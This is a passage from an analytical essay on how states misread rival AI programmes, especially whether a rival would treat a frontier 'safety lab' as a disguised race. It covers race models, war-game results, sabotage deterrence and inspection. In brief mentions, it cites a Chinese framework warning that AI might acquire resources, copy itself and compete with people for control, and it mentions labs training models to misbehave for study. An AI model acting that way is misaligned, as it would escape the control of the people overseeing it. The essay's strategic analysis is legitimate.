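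He also gives figures that are hard to reconcile with a Chinese sprint for AGI. The best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Wang had warned Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. If he meant total spending, these figures make his claim very doubtful.

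CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees with Chan about China's goal. Its analysts accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but argue that the state has "by no means de-emphasized" its pursuit of AGI. They say it funds several routes to AGI, including large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired AI, and systems that connect computers to brains.

Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the same evidence, such as China's enthusiasm for robots. Chan treats humanoid robots as evidence that Beijing prefers practical uses, noting that "embodied AI", meaning AI in machines that move and act, is a priority in the latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) take the same enthusiasm as evidence of a race to AGI, because some people in China expect machines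 to become generally intelligent by learning from the physical world. A factory robot could serve either aim, and official documents do little to settle the question because the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous.

Some readers infer a race from even weaker evidence. Burnham and Fixler (2025) argue in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* that China has learned from the atomic bomb project that talent and steady research funding matter most, and is applying this lesson to AI that will transform warfare. Almost every government that wants a strong economy funds science and tries to attract scientists, so China would be about as likely to do both if it were not racing.

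Neither Chan nor CSET describes Beijing as staking everything on one enormous training run, which is what a "Manhattan Project" for AGI would normally mean. On the public evidence, Washington has probably overestimated how single-minded China is and, at times, how far along it was. The evidence that China has no interest in AGI is much weaker, and several Chinese companies openly pursue it.

### Reasons for suspicion

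China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages civilian companies and researchers to share technology with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so a civilian label is less reassuring in China than elsewhere. In December 2025, a US House committee's letter to the Pentagon named firms as contributors "central to PLA modernization" (House Select Committee on the CCP (2025)). Chan, who is sceptical of the race story, says China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack.

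American law applies this suspicion very broadly. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that a company can qualify for the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" through indirect ownership, mere affiliation, or acting unofficially for the military. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. By July, China had put export and procurement restrictions on some American companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

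American agencies have struggled to agree on which Chinese companies have military ties. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* compared American lists aimed at the Chinese military and found that only 20 of 86 companies appeared on all of them. Similar names can also cause confusion. A report sponsored by the Human Rights Foundation (2025) ties two state-backed laboratories to Chinese surveillance, and one is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

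Chinese officials have recently given Washington clearer reasons for concern. On 13 September 2026, a top official called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and presented it as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Both statements came just after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed pacing the development of frontier AI while arguing for continued export controls on China. Chinese officials therefore had reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would leave China behind.

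The same report says that when Anthropic released Mythos, which finds software flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had. This is the clearest known case of China speeding up because of a particular American model. Beijing responded to what the model could do, and its declared defensive purpose made no visible difference.

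Z.ai's plans would trouble an American analyst for the same reason. Its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for what he called "extreme safety governance", mainly research into how models reach decisions. Z.ai is a company, not a state laboratory, but its pairing of self-improving systems with safety work is much like Hammond's.

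Chinese regulators worry about losing control of AI. The 2025 edition of their safety framework warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Chinese engineers seem less concerned, because they believe that they are months behind the American companies and that such dangers will appear in the United States first. Washington therefore has evidence both that Beijing takes the risks seriously and that it intends to catch up anyway.

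### What Washington misreads

American officials are right that a Chinese laboratory's safety publications cannot rule out military use. Their argument is weaker when they treat state backing, a five-year plan and a company's ambitions as parts of a single strategy. Jervis described this error of seeing a rival as more centralised than it is. The heads of Chinese AI companies may want AGI while ministries want better factories and the army wants better logistics. A broad legal definition of a military company makes these differences easier to overlook.

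Washington also tends to overlook its own part in what it sees China doing. Chan compares China's drive for domestic chips to the Manhattan Project and says the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and the Biden administration's restrictions on advanced chips in 2022 and 2023 greatly accelerated it. Chinese-made chips supplied nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. An American who ignored these controls would see a state arming itself for a race. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry since at least 2014, but the controls made building one urgent.

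The controls also slowed Chinese AI in the short term, as Chan acknowledges. Officials who expected AGI within a few years could reasonably have accepted a stronger Chinese chip industry later in exchange for that delay. But they would be wrong to cite that industry afterwards as independent proof that China had been racing all along.

Washington has most reason to be suspicious about who could use a laboratory's models. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be sincere about safety, but a state-backed laboratory in China would have less room to refuse the army than Anthropic had to refuse the Pentagon. The Shanghai laboratory also releases models openly, so the army may be able to use them without asking.

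## What a suspicious state does next, in models and war games

Washington acted on its suspicion of BAAI by restricting trade with it, which cost little and affected one laboratory. A state that took a rival's frontier training run for a disguised bid for military advantage would face a bigger decision. It could speed up its own programme, sabotage the rival's, bargain for limits or inspections, or do nothing. It could also prepare defences, as Soviet engineers did with countermeasures to SDI.

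No government is known to have decided how to respond to a safety lab it suspects. Researchers have studied similar decisions with mathematical models and simulation games, and strategists have drawn on the history of nuclear weapons. Their work was about weapons or superintelligence, so their conclusions may not apply to a lab with a safety charter.

### When a lagging state gambles

A state that is behind has the most to fear from a rival's new lab. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when such a state would use a dangerous technology before understanding it. In their model, which they describe as preliminary, two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage.

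Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which both can see. In each round a state may wait or deploy. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, such as an accidental war. After each round, each state has the same fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe, so a state may benefit from waiting.

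The winner of the race gets a payoff of 0, and a disaster gives each state a payoff of −1. The loser's payoff is between 0 and −1, and Stafford and colleagues call the size of this loss enmity. Both states would therefore rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

As a simplified example, suppose the laggard's best version has a 39 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 per cent chance of failing harmlessly. Suppose also that the leader will win if the laggard waits or fails. With enmity at 0.3, the laggard's expected loss is 0.30 if it waits and 0.26 if it deploys (0.11 from the risk of disaster and 0.15 from the chance of failing), so it deploys. With enmity at 0.2, the expected loss is 0.20 if it waits and 0.21 if it deploys, so it waits.

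The laggard also waits if it is too weak. If its version had only a 9 per cent chance of winning, its expected loss from deploying would be 0.35 at an enmity of 0.3, which is worse than losing the race. The full model, in which a laggard may catch up while it waits, produces the same pattern. The most reckless state is hostile and behind, but still capable enough to have a real chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues find that the risk of disaster can fall if such a state catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

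A safety charter could matter in this model only through its effect on enmity. Chinese leaders would expect to lose little from an American lab's success if they believed the lab existed for safety, and a great deal if they did not. The lab's restraint alone would not help much. An honest lab resembles a state that keeps learning and chooses to wait, but in the model a state that reaches level 3 always deploys, so a rival that reasoned this way would treat the lab's restraint as a delay before deployment.

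The model fixes the pace of research for both sides, so it cannot show whether suspicion makes a state speed up its research. It shows only whether a state uses what it already has too soon.

In the model, a lab that publishes its safety findings can also make a disaster more likely. In one illustration with enmity at 0.3, neither state deploys its most powerful version if the risk of disaster from doing so is above about 20 per cent. Below about 17 per cent, both deploy it at every stage of the race. A lab that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, and would have to cut it much further to undo the harm. Safety research is more likely to help between bitter enemies, because they may already be deploying their most dangerous versions. The rivals least inclined to trust a safety lab may therefore gain the most from its results.

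### What a state knows about its rival

Real governments cannot see each other's knowledge levels. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study what happens when states know more or less about each other. (Trager worked on both models, so they are not fully independent.)

Each state starts with some research capability and decides how much effort to put into safety, from 0 to 1. If a state with a safety effort of 0.8 wins, it has an 80 per cent chance of deploying the technology without a disaster. But a state's performance is its capability minus its safety effort, and the state with the higher performance wins. Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. Seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 minus the enmity between them.

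The outcome also depends on how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. A state gains a lot by neglecting safety if the smallest lead is certain to win, but little if luck matters a great deal.

For the most decisive race possible, with enmity at 0.9 and both states fully informed about each other, the paper's formulas give these results.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
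|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 89% |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0% |

In the middle case, the laggard gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 by letting the leader win. To win instead, it would have to cut its own safety effort below 0.05, which would make winning worth less than 0.05, so it doesn't try. The smaller the leader's advantage, the more of its own safety it has to give up to discourage the laggard. A leader that is far enough ahead can be perfectly careful and still win, so learning that one side is far behind can lower the risk for both.

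The table also suggests what a mistake could cost. Suppose the leader is really 0.9 ahead but believes its lead is only 0.1. It would choose a safety effort of 0.11 and run an 89 per cent risk of disaster to win a race it could have won with no risk at all. (This goes a step beyond the paper, in which states may be ignorant but are never wrong about the odds. Emery-Xu and colleagues take the point that overestimating a rival raises risk from earlier work by Stafford's group.)

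Their historical example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would soon have hundreds. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961, when the Americans discovered the error, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States still had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the overestimate may explain why the build-up began, but it can't explain most of its size.

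Two other cases in the paper suggest how a rival might respond to a lab's announcement. In October 1957 Americans learned from the Soviet satellite Sputnik that they were narrowly behind. They sped up and launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were and did not race. This is weak evidence that secrecy would prevent a race over AI, since few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb anyway, and satellites would probably find a frontier training site.

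A safety lab that published its models' capabilities would give its rival the information the table assumes it has. A rival that was far behind might give up the race, as the paper argues that Argentina and Brazil gave up any idea of racing the established nuclear powers, but publication might alarm a rival that was close. In the paper's main illustration, full information makes a race more dangerous than secrecy does only when the race is highly decisive, and nobody can yet measure how decisive an AI race would be.

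The two models disagree about close races between bitter rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues find them the most dangerous when they are decisive and both sides are fully informed. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, they can be safer than races with a capable laggard, because states can wait for safer technology and a state that has caught up has less reason to gamble. In Emery-Xu's model, states race once, and the only way to gain on a close rival is to cut safety. The two models therefore imply opposite choices for a government deciding whether to share its lab's methods. To choose between them, the government would need to know whether its rival thought there was time to wait.

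Neither model distinguishes a safety lab's training run from any other. The later one assumes that effort spent on safety is taken away from winning, so it cannot represent a lab that makes its country's AI systems both safer and stronger.

### The Allies and the German bomb

The wartime race for the atomic bomb is a better test of whether overestimating a rival makes a state take more risks. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Physicists in Britain and America, some refugees from Germany, assumed their former colleagues would work on a bomb and might be ahead. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt of the possibility in 1939. German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale, but the Allies did not know this.

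The Americans got their clearest evidence in November 1944, when Samuel Goudsmit read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Goudsmit was the scientific head of Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, and he described the finding in his 1947 book about the mission. Some British intelligence officers already doubted that there was a large German project.

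The Manhattan Project carried on. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the factories that made the bomb's fuel were largely built. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had joined only to forestall a German bomb, but very few of his colleagues did the same. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

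The Allies' overestimate of Germany's bomb program helps explain why they started their own. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But the overestimate cannot explain why physicists who had worried about igniting the atmosphere went ahead with the test after Germany was no longer a rival.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also attribute the acceleration to growing confidence that a bomb was feasible. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and Americans were much surer that a bomb could be built quickly. By 1944 the United States was spending 0.4 per cent of its economic output on the project. Fear of Germany and confidence in the physics grew over the same years, so it is hard to say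 how much each contributed.

If a rival sped up its AI work because it misread a safety lab, proof that the lab had been honest could come too late to stop the programme. Within a few years the rival would have its own data centres and generals with uses for the models.

### Forty-three simulated races

Simulation games let researchers watch people make these choices, though the players are only acting as governments. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

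Four teams play the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies. Games usually had 8 to 12 participants. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses up to two policies and decides where to put its AI researchers and computing power. It may keep some of these choices secret. The teams work towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator decides the outcomes, including whether the final system is safe, partly by rolling dice.

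Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly use words rather than numbers to report how often races formed. Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. In most games, governments also raced through their companies, for example by funding them, and in "a large minority" the states competed directly. In "quite a few", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

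Governments agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in only a few games, and usually at least one team then cheated. Facilitators almost always offered teams the chance to delay their final system because of safety concerns. No team did so, although most games included people who worked on AI or were training to.

These games are good at showing how a plausible crisis could unfold, and they sometimes reveal things that a model would miss. Military build-ups, for example, seemed to destabilise the game less than cyber build-ups, perhaps because everyone could see them. But the games cannot show how probable a race is, because the rules set up a contest and give each team conditions for victory. The facilitators acknowledge that they designed the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Of the 35 games held in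 person, 21 were in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, so when a team playing China attacked, its choice probably reflected what Western players expected of Beijing.

The games offer even less evidence about safety labs. None of the twelve recurring patterns in the paper concerns how a team judged a rival's safety project. Players did learn that talk of safety was weak evidence of safety work, because companies stressed safety to governments and often neglected it in their own research. A designer could test how states judge a rival's safety lab more directly by giving one team such a lab, telling only that team whether the lab was honest, and watching how the rival team responded.

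### Threatening to disable the project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put sabotage at the centre of their strategy. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is the executive whose advertisement told the president that America must win the "AI War". Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that any great power would act if a rival approached superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore want to disable the project, and large data centres are hard to hide or protect. If every government understood this, the paper argues, none would dare to try for a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

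"Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an escalation ladder that runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks and wider conflict. It recommends that governments explain the ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities.

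A safety charter would give a lab little protection under this doctrine. A state should expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and that risk includes accidents. An honest lab would tell the world that it was training dangerous models, which is close to admitting that it poses such a risk. The doctrine would exempt data centres that only run consumer services, but Hammond's lab would do the kind of work it is meant to deter.

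The lab's security could make matters worse, because rivals might see it as preparation to withstand sabotage. Hammond wanted secure, isolated sites to contain the models and prevent theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences, because a project that rivals cannot disable would upset the balance.

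*Against racing to AGI* regards deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, partly because it would slow both sides, but raises serious objections. Sabotage would probably delay the most advanced systems without permanently stopping AI progress, and it could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves compare covert interference to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Iran repaired the damage and continued to enrich uranium, which supports the objection that sabotage only delays progress.

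Secret interference also creates new chances for misperception. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win. A lab might also blame an innocent rival for a training run that failed for ordinary reasons.

A rival that quietly damaged a safety lab's models could also cause the lab's researchers to publish false conclusions about how to control AI. Other countries, including the saboteur, could then build unsafe systems based on those results.

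The doctrine has not had a real test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that it already describes the situation between the AI powers, but there is no public record of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier training run. The history they cite only partly supports their claim. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

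### When the reasons to race are reasons not to

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want the United States to race to superintelligence must believe that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments are rational and understand this. But those governments would then see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. The advantage could be decisive only if AI improved very suddenly, which is also when developers would find it hardest to control. And the few people who controlled such a system could overpower American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

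If China can steal the American project's results, it keeps pace and the United States gains no lasting lead, but if it can't, it has more reason to use force. A safety lab would face a similar problem, because leaks that showed a rival what the lab was doing would also give it the model.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. The table below, adapted from their example, shows the payoffs to the state choosing between the two rows.

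| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

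The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. If it were 12, each state would race whatever it expected of the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a race could accept the rest of the argument and dispute only that number.

These payoffs are also much more favorable to a suspected lab than those in the earlier worked example, where the imaginary analyst put the chance of a disguise at 0.41. If an honest lab counts as holding back, *p* is 0.59, and under these payoffs the rival does nothing. The rival accelerated in the earlier example because the threshold for accelerating was lower.

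But Katzke and Futerman would probably not count an honest safety lab as holding back. They want a treaty to cover any project that develops frontier general-purpose systems, whatever its declared purpose, and a safety lab could lose control of its model just as any other developer could. Rivals could use the pair's argument to distinguish a frontier training run from most civilian AI work, but not a safety lab's run from a racing state's.

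Another of their examples shows how a state could choose to build a superintelligence despite the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of one it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America abstains. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a state that cares only about survival builds. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building below 10 per cent to change that choice. If a safety lab reduced the risk of losing control to 5 per cent, the agreement would have to bring the chance of China building below 5 per cent. As in the model by Stafford and colleagues, partial success in safety research could make restraint harder.

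Katzke and Futerman expect states to keep an agreement largely because a race would be so dangerous for them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply to this sort of proposal that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, and that states will break treaties unless they fear the use of force. Players in the war games often cheated, which gives the second view some support, but they were trying to win and may have cheated for that reason.

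An authoritarian ruler might not see concentrated power as a danger, which would remove one of Katzke and Futerman's three reasons for restraint. Their argument also assumes that governments are well informed, but Washington and Beijing have often misread each other. Finally, they cite the war games as evidence for their warning that lagging states attack, so that warning is not independent of the games.

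### What inspectors could tell apart

Both papers propose that states bargain over what they can check in each other's data centres. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that this is hardest for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

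Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could identify a superintelligence project fairly easily, because its data centres would be enormous and separate from those used for everyday AI. They add that this may change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or need much less computing. A safety lab's data centre would be just as large and separate, so inspectors could confirm that it was training a frontier model, but they would still have to work out why.

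Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it was creating new destabilising models, without exposing its secrets. Such an inspection might confirm a company's claim to be running a chatbot, but a safety lab that trained models to misbehave on purpose would fail it even if the lab was honest about its work.

They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states together halt a project. A safety lab could make better use of this idea than of the inspections. A racing state would be very reluctant to let its rival stop the run when it was about to win. An honest lab would lose some work if the rival used the switch without good reason, but a pause would not defeat the lab's purpose. Accepting the switch would therefore be a costly signal of the kind Glaser and Kydd describe. The switch would cover only the data centre,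 though, so the rival would still need some assurance that nobody had copied the weights elsewhere.
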